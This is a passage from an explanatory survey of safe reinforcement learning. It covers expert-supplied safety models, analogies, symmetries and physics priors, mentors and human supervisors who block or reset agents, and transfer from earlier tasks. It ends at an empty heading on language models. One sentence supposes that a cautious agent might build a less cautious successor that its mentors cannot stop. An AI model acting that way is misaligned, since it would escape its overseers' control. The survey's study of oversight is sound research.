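Often only a few variables affect safety. A taxi that must not run out of fuel has to keep track of its location and fuel, but the passenger's destination doesn't affect that risk. Simão's AlwaysSafe algorithm uses this to limit what the expert must supply. It starts with the variables that directly determine the cost, then keeps adding the parents of the variables it has included until no new ones appear. It treats states that agree on all these variables as one state in a small safety model.

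The expert has to supply this small model in full, including its probabilities and costs, so qualitative knowledge alone is not enough. The agent learns the rest, such as where passengers wait and what earns a reward. As in DOPE, the safety constraint limits the expected total cost of an episode.

One of Simão's test problems shows why the safety model isn't enough for good performance. The agent faces one of two situations, and a risky action has a cost of 1 in both. The expected cost can be at most 0.1.

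| Situation | Probability | Reward for the risky action | Reward for the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 10% | 0 | 1 |

The safety model merges the two situations because they are equally dangerous. A policy based on this model alone can take the risky action at most 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A better policy takes the risky action with probability 1/9 in the first situation and never in the second. Its expected cost is also 0.1, but its average reward is 0.20.

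However, the agent has to know that the first situation occurs 90% of the time to choose 1/9. If it optimistically assumes 80%, it takes the risky action with probability 1/8, and the expected cost rises to 0.1125.

AlwaysSafe therefore goes through the following steps before an episode:

1. It uses the data so far to work out a range for each unknown probability.
2. It computes an ambitious policy that distinguishes all states and is optimistic about reward.
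3. It calculates the highest expected cost this policy could have for any probabilities within the ranges.
4. If that cost is above the limit, it repeats the computation with a stricter limit.
5. If no ambitious policy passes, it uses the cautious policy from the safety model.

If the agent knows only that the first situation occurs between 80% and 100% of the time, it can take the risky action there with probability 0.1, which is safe even if that situation always occurs. This earns 0.19, already more than the cautious policy earns. Simão proves that, if the safety model is correct, AlwaysSafe keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability. He leaves open how well it works when the safety model is only approximately correct.

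In simulations of five small problems, AlwaysSafe stayed within the limit throughout learning, while OptCMDP, the optimistic algorithm that also broke the limit in the DOPE experiments, exceeded it in early episodes. AlwaysSafe also found the best policy in three of the problems, including the one above. Simão used narrower ranges in these experiments than the proof requires.

The other two problems show the method's limits. In one, the taxi was not allowed to run out of fuel at all, so AlwaysSafe could not tighten the limit and had to rely on the cautious policy. That policy ignores the passenger, so it was safe but never became optimal. In the other, an agent had to walk past a cliff, and every variable affected the cost. The safety model was then as large as the full model, and the expert would have had to supply all of the dynamics.

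### Practising on a safer rope

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) replaces the safety model with similarities between situations. Its example is Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. Someone preparing for such a walk would want to practise on a similar rope a few feet above the ground, because a step has the same effect on both ropes.

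The expert describes an analogy in two parts. A function α says which outcomes correspond, for example that being one metre along the practice rope corresponds to being one metre along the high one. A number Δ limits how much the probabilities of corresponding outcomes can differ in total:

Σ |T(s, a, s') − T(s̃, ã, α(s'))| ≤ Δ

Here T(s, a, s') is the probability that action a in state s leads to s', and s̃ and ã are the state and action in the other situation. If the ropes behave identically, Δ is 0. If Δ is 0.1 and a step succeeds 90% of the time on the practice rope, it succeeds between 85% and 95% of the time on the high rope.

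For a tightrope walker, this is not precise enough. With Δ = 0.1, a fall that never happens on the practice rope could still have a probability of 5% on the high one. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ, and that the agent knows τ. If τ is 5%, the agent can treat an outcome as impossible once it has shown that the outcome's probability is below 5%. The analogies it relies on must be accurate to within τ/4, or 0.0125. The expert therefore has to supply a number with an analogy, as with a smoothness bound.

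The agent also starts with a set of states and actions that the expert has declared safe, and it can move freely within this set. Its algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), adds an action at the edge of the set only if it can show that the agent can return safely from every possible outcome. To show that the high rope is safe, the walker has to learn on the practice rope how to cross, turn around and return.

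ASE first works out which route would be best if the unknown parts turned out well, then gathers the data that would show whether this route is safe, rather than exploring everything it safely could. If the analogies let ASE certify every return path it needs, it eventually performs nearly as well as the best safe policy. With high probability, it also never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This is much stronger than a guarantee for each step, since small risks add up over a long run.

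Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in a grid world with islands surrounded by danger, and in a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete. In the game, the agent could apply what it had learned about a surface to other places with the same surface. ASE and the other safe algorithms never entered an unsafe state. Three standard exploration algorithms entered the following numbers on average:

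| Algorithm | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 915 | 768 |

All three algorithms had the same analogies as ASE and used them to learn faster, but nothing kept the algorithms inside a safe set. In the grid world, MBIE still had dozens of accidents, though far fewer than R-Max, probably because MBIE concentrates on promising routes while R-Max tries everything.

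### Symmetries

A symmetry is an exact analogy that holds everywhere. A transformation g that maps each state s to gs and each action a to ga is a symmetry if it leaves all rewards and transition probabilities unchanged. If a is the best action in s, then ga is the best action in gs. *SWAP* (2026) builds left-right symmetry into the controller of a parkour robot. The controller must respond to a mirrored situation with the mirrored action, so the robot doesn't have to learn each manoeuvre separately for the left and right sides.

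*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much data an agent saves by knowing a symmetry of the problem. If a symmetry maps one state to another, the two belong to the same orbit, and the agent has to learn about only one state in each orbit. On a ring of 40 positions that all look alike, each orbit has 40 members, so the upper bound on the number of poor episodes falls by a factor of 40. In *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025), the regret bound for Q-learning, a standard algorithm, similarly depends on the number of orbits instead of the number of state-action pairs.

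The measured savings on the ring grew quickly with its size:

| Positions on the ring | Steps without symmetry | Steps with symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 |
| 30 | 3,016 | 997 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 |

Mazouz and colleagues also trained agents to solve Rubik's cubes. Using symmetry made almost no difference on the ordinary 3 × 3 cube, but on the 5 × 5 cube it raised the share of puzzles solved from 43% to between 81% and 84%, depending on the method. The simpler method turned each cube to a standard orientation before the agent saw it, and worked at least as well as a specially designed neural network. Agents also learned faster with symmetry in two simulated robot tasks, stacking blocks and assembling nuts. *SymmGrid* (2026) lists savings of 3 to 13 times in earlier work on robots.

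*Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) uses symmetry to help a neural network learn a control barrier function for swarms of robots that must not collide. Two robots approaching each other from north and south are in as much danger as two approaching from east and west, so the network has to learn only one of these cases. In simulations, the method was safer than earlier ones and also worked for larger and denser swarms than those in training. But the network learns from examples of both safe and unsafe situations, so someone has to produce the unsafe ones, preferably in a simulator.

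### What happens where a symmetry fails

Few real environments are perfectly symmetric. A robot in an empty room can treat all directions alike, but a single cabinet breaks the symmetry. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) shows that assuming symmetry where it fails can cause errors far beyond that spot. An agent estimates the value of each state from the states that follow it, so an error in one state carries over to the states that lead to it. The resulting error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large as the original, where γ is the weight of a reward one step later. For γ = 0.99, that is a factor of 100.

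In a grid world, agents that strictly assumed symmetry got worse much faster than the others as the number of obstacles increased. When controlling a simulated robot arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, they became unstable or failed completely.

Chang and colleagues let the agent learn where the symmetry holds. It trains one model that has to obey the symmetry and another that doesn't, and stops using the symmetry wherever their outputs differ strongly. This agent remained stable and had the best results on the robot arm. It did slightly worse than strictly symmetric agents on a simulated swimmer, whose symmetry is nearly exact.

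The remedy does little for safety during learning. The two models' predictions about the cabinet differ only after the agent has data from there, which usually means that it has already bumped into it. An expert who claims that all directions are alike also has to say where they aren't, or an algorithm that relies on the claim may certify an action as safe when it leads to a collision.

### Laws of physics

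An expert often knows which laws a machine obeys but not its masses or frictions. For a pendulum with a motor, the law has the form

M · (angular acceleration) = torque − V'(angle)

where M measures the pendulum's inertia, V is its potential energy and V' is the slope of V. An ordinary neural network would have to learn how the acceleration depends on the angle, the speed and the torque together. A Lagrangian neural network learns only M and V and takes the rest from the law. Whatever M and V it learns, the predicted energy stays constant when the motor is off. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) describes this built-in conservation of energy as a key advantage of such models.

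A Lagrangian network spares the expert from deriving the complete equations of motion, which often takes weeks for a complex system, according to *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026). The expert mainly has to know that the system is mechanical and which coordinates describe it.

*Integrating Lagrangian Neural Networks into the Dyna Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent on both real data and data that a Lagrangian neural network generates. The agent needed less real data than an earlier method that also used physics.

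A looser approach penalises a network during training whenever its predictions break a physical law. According to the survey *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026), the main appeal of this approach is that it works with almost any type of network. One of the survey's examples is a drone model penalised for violating Newton's equations. A penalty makes violations less likely but, unlike the Lagrangian form, does not rule them out.

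A model can conserve energy exactly and still be wrong. For example, a network that learns half the true value of M still conserves energy, but it predicts accelerations twice as large as the true ones. A real pendulum also loses energy to friction, which the equation above leaves out.

### Why structure alone rarely certifies the first action

Knowing that the heater's equation is linear and has only two unknowns, a and b, lets the agent learn quickly from each trial. But without ranges for a and b, almost every first action could still be unsafe.

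In the system with ten variables, each of the 80 unknown probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1 before the agent has any data. If one of them is the probability that an action causes a disaster, the agent cannot certify that the action is safe, even though there are only 80 unknowns instead of a million. Roderick and colleagues say that no guarantee for the first step is possible without some knowledge about safety, such as an initial safe set or known dynamics.

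Methods for real machines therefore combine structure with other safety measures. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) assumes that an action's effect on the next state is proportional to the action's size. This makes safe actions easier to compute, but the safety constraint still needs a margin for model error, which the method estimates from the model's prediction errors. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025), a tutorial, likewise adds Lyapunov functions, barrier functions or predictive control to models that already obey the laws of physics.

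In exceptional cases, the structure alone is enough to identify a safe action. A pendulum released from rest with the motor off will not swing higher than its starting point, whatever its mass and friction. An agent that knows only that the pendulum can't gain energy by itself can therefore safely let it swing, provided nothing is in the way below that height. This knowledge doesn't show that switching on the motor is safe, because the motor can add energy.

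Structure is more useful for safety when the expert already knows that some action is safe. If a robot is symmetric and an engineer knows that a certain left turn is safe on an empty floor, the engineer can conclude without any trials that the corresponding right turn is safe too. On the ring of 40 positions, an action known to be safe at one position would be safe at all 40.

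## Can the expert answer questions during learning instead?

Most of the experts described so far finish their work before the agent starts acting. A caretaker could instead remain available during learning and tell the agent what to do when it asks. Berkenkamp suggests a version in which the algorithm asks humans only infrequently.

Answering a question about one situation is easier for an expert than making a general statement. A caretaker who is told that the room is at 24 °C, the heater is on and a window is open can say "turn it off" without knowing a Lipschitz constant or having thought about windows in advance. Judging single cases was also the easier task in Greenman and colleagues' tests of safety rules. However, the mentor (the person or policy that the agent consults) must be available during learning, and somebody has to decide when the mentor is needed.

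### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent exploring every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They also designed Mentee, an agent that never explores by itself. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. It is more likely to defer when it expects that letting the mentor act for the next few steps would considerably change its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy.

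Mentee has two guarantees, both of which hold with probability 1:

- The probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero.
- In the long run, its expected future reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero.

The first holds because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Both assume that Mentee's prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The second also requires that rewards in the distant future count for little.

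Neither guarantee comes with a time limit. The second, like asymptotic optimality, does not account for what the agent has lost through earlier mistakes. Cohen and colleagues state that only the exploration is safe, so Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on a mistaken belief.

An approximate version of Mentee ran on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor was a program that knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

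### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a guarantee with a rate. They score each action by its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, assuming that none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities over T steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's on the same sequence of situations, so if the mentor's chance is 99% and the agent's is 97%, the regret is 0.02. The goal is for both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

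The agent can't ask about every situation, so it has to reuse old answers. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there, then for any other situation x'

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x'))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x')

Suppose the caretaker said to turn the heater off at 24 °C, and L is 0.001 per degree. If the agent also turns it off at 24.5 °C, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most 0.0005 from what it would be under the caretaker's own choice at that temperature. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it needs to measure distances between situations.

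This assumption alone is not enough. The possible situations could form a line divided into many short sections, with the right action in each section unrelated to the right action in the others. A question then provides information about only one section. Each wrong guess does very little harm, but the harm adds up. With L = 1 and a line of length 1, an agent that asks 100 questions in 10,000 steps has about a one-in-three chance of getting through 1,000 such sections. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has only a 2% chance of getting through about 31,600 sections, although the mentor would certainly get through. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose share of steps on which it asks questions approaches zero, there is an environment of this kind in which its regret approaches 1.

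They exclude such cases by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. (Technically, the class must have a finite VC dimension, and the environment must not be able to pick situations too precisely, or it must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.) "Heat whenever the room is colder than some fixed temperature" describes such a class. Their algorithm then does the following at each step:

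1. It proposes an action by drawing one of the policies the mentor might be following, with more weight on those that have matched the mentor's answers.
2. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that action.
3. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

It also asks at random times, to keep the weights accurate. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each mistake cheap.

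Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Here, regret compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. An agent that falls into a pit on its first step therefore loses everything the mentor would have earned afterwards, which Mentee's guarantee would overlook. For a situation described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

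T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound allows the following shares of steps with a question:

| Numbers describing a situation | In a million steps | In a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (room temperature) | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 (a pendulum's angle and speed) | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 13 (a drone) | 61% | 48% |

Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" for large n. The agent needs answers from across the space of situations, which grows exponentially with n. They expect recorded data to reduce the number of questions considerably. Someone still has to supply the class of mentor policies and a reliable measure of similarity, although Plaut and colleagues describe the agent as having no prior knowledge.

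### Golden Handcuffs

Another way to decide when to ask is to make the agent averse to anything new. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) proposes an agent whose true rewards always lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, this agent can gain little from a novel plan but, according to its prior, could lose a lot.

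The agent constantly estimates the best future reward it can expect, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. If it assigns a probability p to receiving −L forever from now on, this estimate can be at most

1 − (L + 1)p

With L = 999 and p = 0.2%, the estimate is −1. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the estimate is −1 or lower, so a suspicion of 0.2% is enough to make it defer here.

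It also hands control to a mentor at random times to find out how well the mentors do. It does this at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor then stays in charge for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the weight of a reward one step later.

Ebtekar and Cohen's first guarantee limits how often the agent's expected future reward is at least ε below that of the best mentor, for any ε above zero. It excludes mentors that the agent almost never picks. The expected number of such steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), or roughly 10,000 steps in a million, ignoring constants. As with Mentee, the comparison ignores earlier irreversible mistakes.

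The second guarantee is about those mistakes. Let E be an event that a computer program can recognise, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, then the agent never triggers E by its own choice until a mentor has triggered it. The reason is that the agent's prior includes every computable environment, and in some of them the first occurrence of E starts an endless run of −L. The simpler E is, the more probable those environments are under the prior, and the agent can't refute them with experience because E has never happened. But every additional bit needed to describe E doubles the required L. An event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times as large.

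The mentors would have a lot of work. With γ = 0.99 and the schedule from the proof, a handover around step one million lasts 230 steps and the agent acts for only about 100 steps between handovers, so the mentors are in control about 70% of the time. Around step one billion, they are still in control 26% of the time. The expected number of additional handovers for safety is finite, but the bound on it grows in proportion to L. For L = 999 and a true environment with a prior probability of 2^(−100), the bound is about 7 million steps.

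Nobody can run this agent exactly, because its prior is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments with an approximation. They add that the agent avoids good novelties along with bad ones, so it cannot achieve anything that requires doing something no mentor has done. It might also build a successor that lacks this caution, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop that successor.

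### Supervisors who block actions

In experiments with real people, someone usually watches the agent and steps in, rather than waiting for it to ask. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes such arrangements as "protocol programs" that sit between the agent and its environment and can change the actions, states or rewards that pass through. The supervisor doesn't need to know how the learning algorithm works, so the same program works with any agent.

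The main example is a grid with pits of lava. When the agent tries to step into one, the program blocks the action, leaves the agent on the same square and gives it a reward of −200 or less, so the agent learns to avoid the move without ever entering the lava.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human supervision during learning in three Atari games. They defined a catastrophe for each game, such as shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set the network's blocking threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe in their data, so it also blocked some safe actions.

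Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, where the character can die in many ways, the death rate fell from 1 in 200 frames to 1 in 10,000.

Large penalties without blocking worked less well, because agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, the agent gradually forgot how bad the catastrophe was and relearned this only by causing it again. The blocking network therefore has to stay in place after training. It can be reused with other agents, since the *Pong* network also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing them.

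The main obstacle is that human supervision is slow. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would take years of human time for other Atari games. Abel and colleagues used programs instead of people in their experiments because of the workload.

Later methods are designed to reduce how much a person must watch the robot. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognise states they cannot leave on their own, such as having pushed an object off a table. The robot learns to avoid these states and calls for help if it enters one. This reduces monitoring, but the person helps only after the mistake has happened. *UniIntervene++* (October 2026) notes that robot systems with human takeovers still generally rely on the operator to watch, decide when to intervene and make the correction. It trains a second agent to do all three and keeps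 the human as a last resort.

### Teachers who reset the agent

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes a teacher that rescues the learner from danger, much as a parent catches a child who is learning to ride a bicycle instead of explaining how to balance. The expert supplies several interventions, each with a set of trigger states and a way to return the learner from them to a safe state. If the trigger states surround all the dangerous states, the learner is always rescued before it can reach a dangerous one.

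The teacher doesn't need to know how to perform the task or how the environment works in general, though designing the interventions may require some local knowledge of the dynamics. The algorithm limits how often the learner may trigger interventions so that it doesn't come to rely on them.

The choice of intervention affects how well the learner learns. In a grid world with icy lakes, a rescue that moved the learner back one step let it discover the goal, but it did little to avoid mistakes because they had few consequences. A rescue that returned it to the start made it less likely to explore far enough to find the goal. Over 30 successive learners, the teacher learned to begin with the one-step rescue and then switch to the return to the start.

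In a simulated moon landing, the teacher chose between a narrow and a wide funnel above the landing pad. A spacecraft that left the funnel, or approached the pad too fast or too tilted, went back to a safe state.

| Intervention | Failures during training, per learner | Successful landings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 72.4% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 81.4% |
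| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% |

The best sequence performed nearly as well as learning without a teacher, with fewer than 1/700 as many failures. It also worked for learners with noisy sensors, which failed 2.95 times on average during training instead of 1,651.9 times. No person had to watch, because the interventions were automatic. However, the simulated teacher could stop a falling spacecraft in mid-air. On a real machine, the expert has to supply a physically possible rescue, such as an aircraft's stall prevention system, and that rescue raises the same questions as any other fallback policy.

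### Questions about behaviour that has not happened

An agent can also ask questions before it takes any action. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Reddy et al., 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that uses a model of the dynamics to generate short sequences of behaviour and asks a user to give each step a reward. A neural network learns to predict these rewards. Once the user is satisfied with the predictions, an agent plans its actions using the dynamics model and the learned rewards.

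The method invents four kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour about whose reward the network is most uncertain
- behaviour that the network rates highly, which can reveal that it rewards the wrong thing
- behaviour that the network rates as very bad, which teaches it about unsafe states
- behaviour unlike anything the user has seen so far

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. It trained from the lower left corner, where it could find the goal without coming near the trap, and then had to start from the upper right corner, close to the trap. When the expert answered questions only about the agents' real behaviour, the agents never learned about the trap and crashed in most runs. With ReQueST, the expert answered questions about imaginary visits to the trap, and with enough questions the crash rate fell to 0%. In a car racing game with images as input, ReQueST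 agents earned clearly more reward than agents trained with the other methods.

The users in these tests were simulated, so we learn little from the results about how reliably people label imagined scenes or how quickly they tire of it. The method also needs a dynamics model before the first question. Leike and Reddy train theirs on safe demonstrations or on random behaviour, but random behaviour would be dangerous on a real machine. If the model is wrong about what happens near a cliff, the user may correctly label events that could never occur and never be asked about the real danger.

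### Mentors who are wrong, slow or unaware

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. A mentor's small risks add up over a long run, and an agent with zero regret would do no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that if nobody can provide an almost perfectly safe mentor, it may be better not to build the application. With Golden Handcuffs, a mentor's mistake also weakens later protection, because the agent no longer treats that event as new. Even a good mentor may struggle after taking over in a situation they would never have got into themselves.

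Abel and colleagues consider a supervisor who misjudges the value of actions by up to β. If the supervisor blocks an action only when its estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate, the best action is never blocked, and every action that remains is at most 4β worse. For example, suppose β is 5, the best action is worth 100 but estimated at 95, and another action is worth 80 but estimated at 85. The estimates differ by exactly 10, or 2β, so the second action stays available although it is 20 points worse. If 20 points is the difference between a dented wheel and a crash, the supervisor's estimates are not accurate enough. The proof also covers only one mistake at a time, so the losses from repeated mistakes can add up to more than 4β.

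Some dangers develop faster than a person can react. Saunders and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for inherently fast tasks, and they chose catastrophes that the supervisor could prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in *Pong* would not have qualified, because the decisive error often happens hundreds of frames earlier. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, accepts that help the agent asks for may come late, and recommends that the agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until it arrives, which works only if the agent can wait safely.

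Blocking also requires the supervisor to recognise every danger, which demonstrating an action does not. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. A caretaker who always vents the boiler before restarting it will show the agent the safe order, even without knowing that the other order can cause an explosion. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking where supervisors can be trusted to spot dangers, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent.

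An agent that decides when to ask for help must detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation, which can be difficult. Plaut describes experiments with the video game *CoinRun*, in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. The agent could ask a mentor to take over, but several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best rules were simple. The first was to ask when the agent's policy did not clearly favour one action, and the second was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, which made help more likely the longer a level took. The second rule worked only because running to the wall did no harm; if the wall had been a cliff, the agent would often have gone over it before asking.

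## Can earlier tasks or language models supply the knowledge?

A mentor has to be available while the agent learns, but sometimes the same information already exists elsewhere. A company that has installed heaters in fifty buildings has records of what went wrong there, and language models' training text contains a lot about boilers and frozen pipes. An algorithm can try to extract safety knowledge from either source, though someone still has to judge whether it applies to the new building.

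### Actions that were bad in every earlier task

Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, start with an agent that has already learned several tasks in one environment, such as reaching four different places in a building. For each task, the agent has learned Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Walking north is bad for some destinations and good for others, but walking into a wall is bad for all of them. The method finds such actions and steers the agent away from them in the next task:

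1. For each state and action, it calculates how far the action's Q-value falls short of the best one in each old task.
2. It selects the actions whose shortfall is large on average and similar across the tasks.
3. It infers the reward that each selected action must have earned, which is Q(s, a) − γ · (best Q-value in the next state), where γ is the weight of a reward one step later.
4. It learns a separate Q-function, the prior, from these inferred rewards alone.
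5. In the new task, if the agent wants to explore with an action that the prior rates below average for that state, the method makes it choose again, with a probability of 95%.

Suppose the best Q-value next to a wall is 0.5 and γ is 0.95. Bumping into the wall has a Q-value of −0.525 and leaves the agent where it is, so the inferred reward is −0.525 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −1, which is the penalty for a collision. An expert therefore supplied this knowledge by putting the penalty into the rewards of the old tasks.

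Karimpanal and colleagues also calculate how much a flawed prior helps. Let C be the share of unsafe actions that the prior recognises as unsafe, ρ the probability of using the prior, A the number of actions and U the number of unsafe ones. Compared with purely random exploration, the probability of an unsafe exploratory action is multiplied by

1 − ρ(A·C − U) / (A − U)

With four possible moves, one of them unsafe, and ρ = 0.95, this gives:

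| Unsafe actions the prior recognises | Unsafe exploration that remains |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 25% | 100% |

Even a perfect prior leaves 5%, because the method keeps ρ below 1 so that the agent can still try everything. The prior therefore makes accidents less frequent, but a first accident can still happen.

In a simulated navigation task with twelve hazards, Karimpanal and colleagues found that the prior reduced collisions. They gave the constraint explicitly to another algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, which was much safer still but learned the task poorly.

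The old and new tasks must share their states, actions and dynamics, and may differ only in their rewards. Karimpanal and colleagues also tested changed environments, using the old prior as a starting point for learning a new one on four altered maps. It helped on the three maps where they had added or removed obstacles. On the fourth, they had moved most obstacles two squares up and to the right, and starting from the old prior was slightly worse than starting without one. The agent also learned the original tasks by colliding with things, so the method suits cases where early mistakes do little harm, as in a simulator.

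### Learning about a whole family of tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from little data. The dynamics and constraints may differ between tasks, but all the tasks must come from the same probability distribution.

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first provable safety guarantees in this setting. They bound the average constraint violation across tasks, and the bound is tighter when the tasks are more similar. Because the bound applies only to the average, it still allows a serious violation in a single task, such as frozen pipes in one building.

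Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, want the agent to stay safe in every state it visits. Their agent estimates the probability of never breaking the constraint after an action, given the current state and its belief about which task it faces. Suppose half of the company's buildings have strong heaters, and only weak heaters are safe to run at full power. In a new building, the estimate for full power is at most 50%. If a gentle test lowers the probability of a strong heater to 1%, the estimate can rise to 99%, although the room's temperature has not changed. If the estimate for the agent's preferred action is too low, a second policy, trained only for safety, acts instead.

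The experiments used a simulated running robot with a speed limit of 1.5. Each task rewarded the robot for running at a different target speed between 0 and 3, so about half of the targets exceeded the limit. After training on 100 targets, the robot kept violations close to zero on 30 new ones, giving up reward when the target was too fast. PEARL, a standard method without a safety mechanism, often broke the limit. Adding a constraint on expected cost to PEARL reduced violations, but they were still clearly more frequent than with the new method. The mathematics behind the estimate assumes exact beliefs, but the experiments approximated them with neural networks, so the low violation rate is an empirical result.

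An algorithm can guarantee safety on each new task, but it needs to train on other tasks first. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) do this training in a simulator where violations do no harm. Their algorithm samples tasks from the task distribution and keeps a representative set, skipping any task nearly identical to one it already has. It then learns a good policy for each representative task, and one cautious policy that is safe, with a margin, on all of them.

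On the real task, the algorithm picks the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward and mixes it with the cautious policy, which plays a role similar to DOPE's fallback policy. If the cautious policy's margin is a tenth of the largest possible margin, the candidate initially runs in about 5% of episodes. Its share rises as long as the observed rewards and costs match the predictions. If they don't, the algorithm discards the candidate and tries the next one. With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs keeps the expected cost within the limit.

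How much data this saves depends on the number of representatives. The best comparable method that doesn't use earlier tasks needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states squared, multiplied by the number of actions, which is 9,604 for a 7 × 7 grid with four moves. If the tasks differ in only one number between 0 and 1, such as how slippery the floor is, about ten representatives cover them to within a tenth. If they differ in six such numbers, the same precision takes about a million representatives. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, and acknowledge that earlier tasks bring little benefit when the tasks vary this much.

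The expert no longer has to describe the new system, but must vouch that the simulator's tasks include it. A single policy must also be safe on every task in the family. Such a policy may not exist even when each task has its own safe policy, as with the heater whose actuator might be weak or strong.

### Learning the uncertainty model

Earlier tasks can also help with the inputs that experts find hardest to supply. A Gaussian process needs a kernel and a length scale, and a length scale that is too long makes safe Bayesian optimisation unsafe. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2023) learn the statistical model from recorded data instead of having an engineer design it.

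A model trained on a few similar machines can become overconfident. *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* reports that earlier methods of this kind often had this problem, and introduces F-PACOH, a training method that raises the model's uncertainty wherever the old tasks provided little data. Rothfuss and colleagues build on this method. If none of the fifty buildings ever ran its heater above 80% power, the model should be about as uncertain in that range as if it had been trained on no buildings. However, data from earlier buildings, no matter how much there is, can't show that the fifty-first building resembles them.

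### Language models that write the constraint

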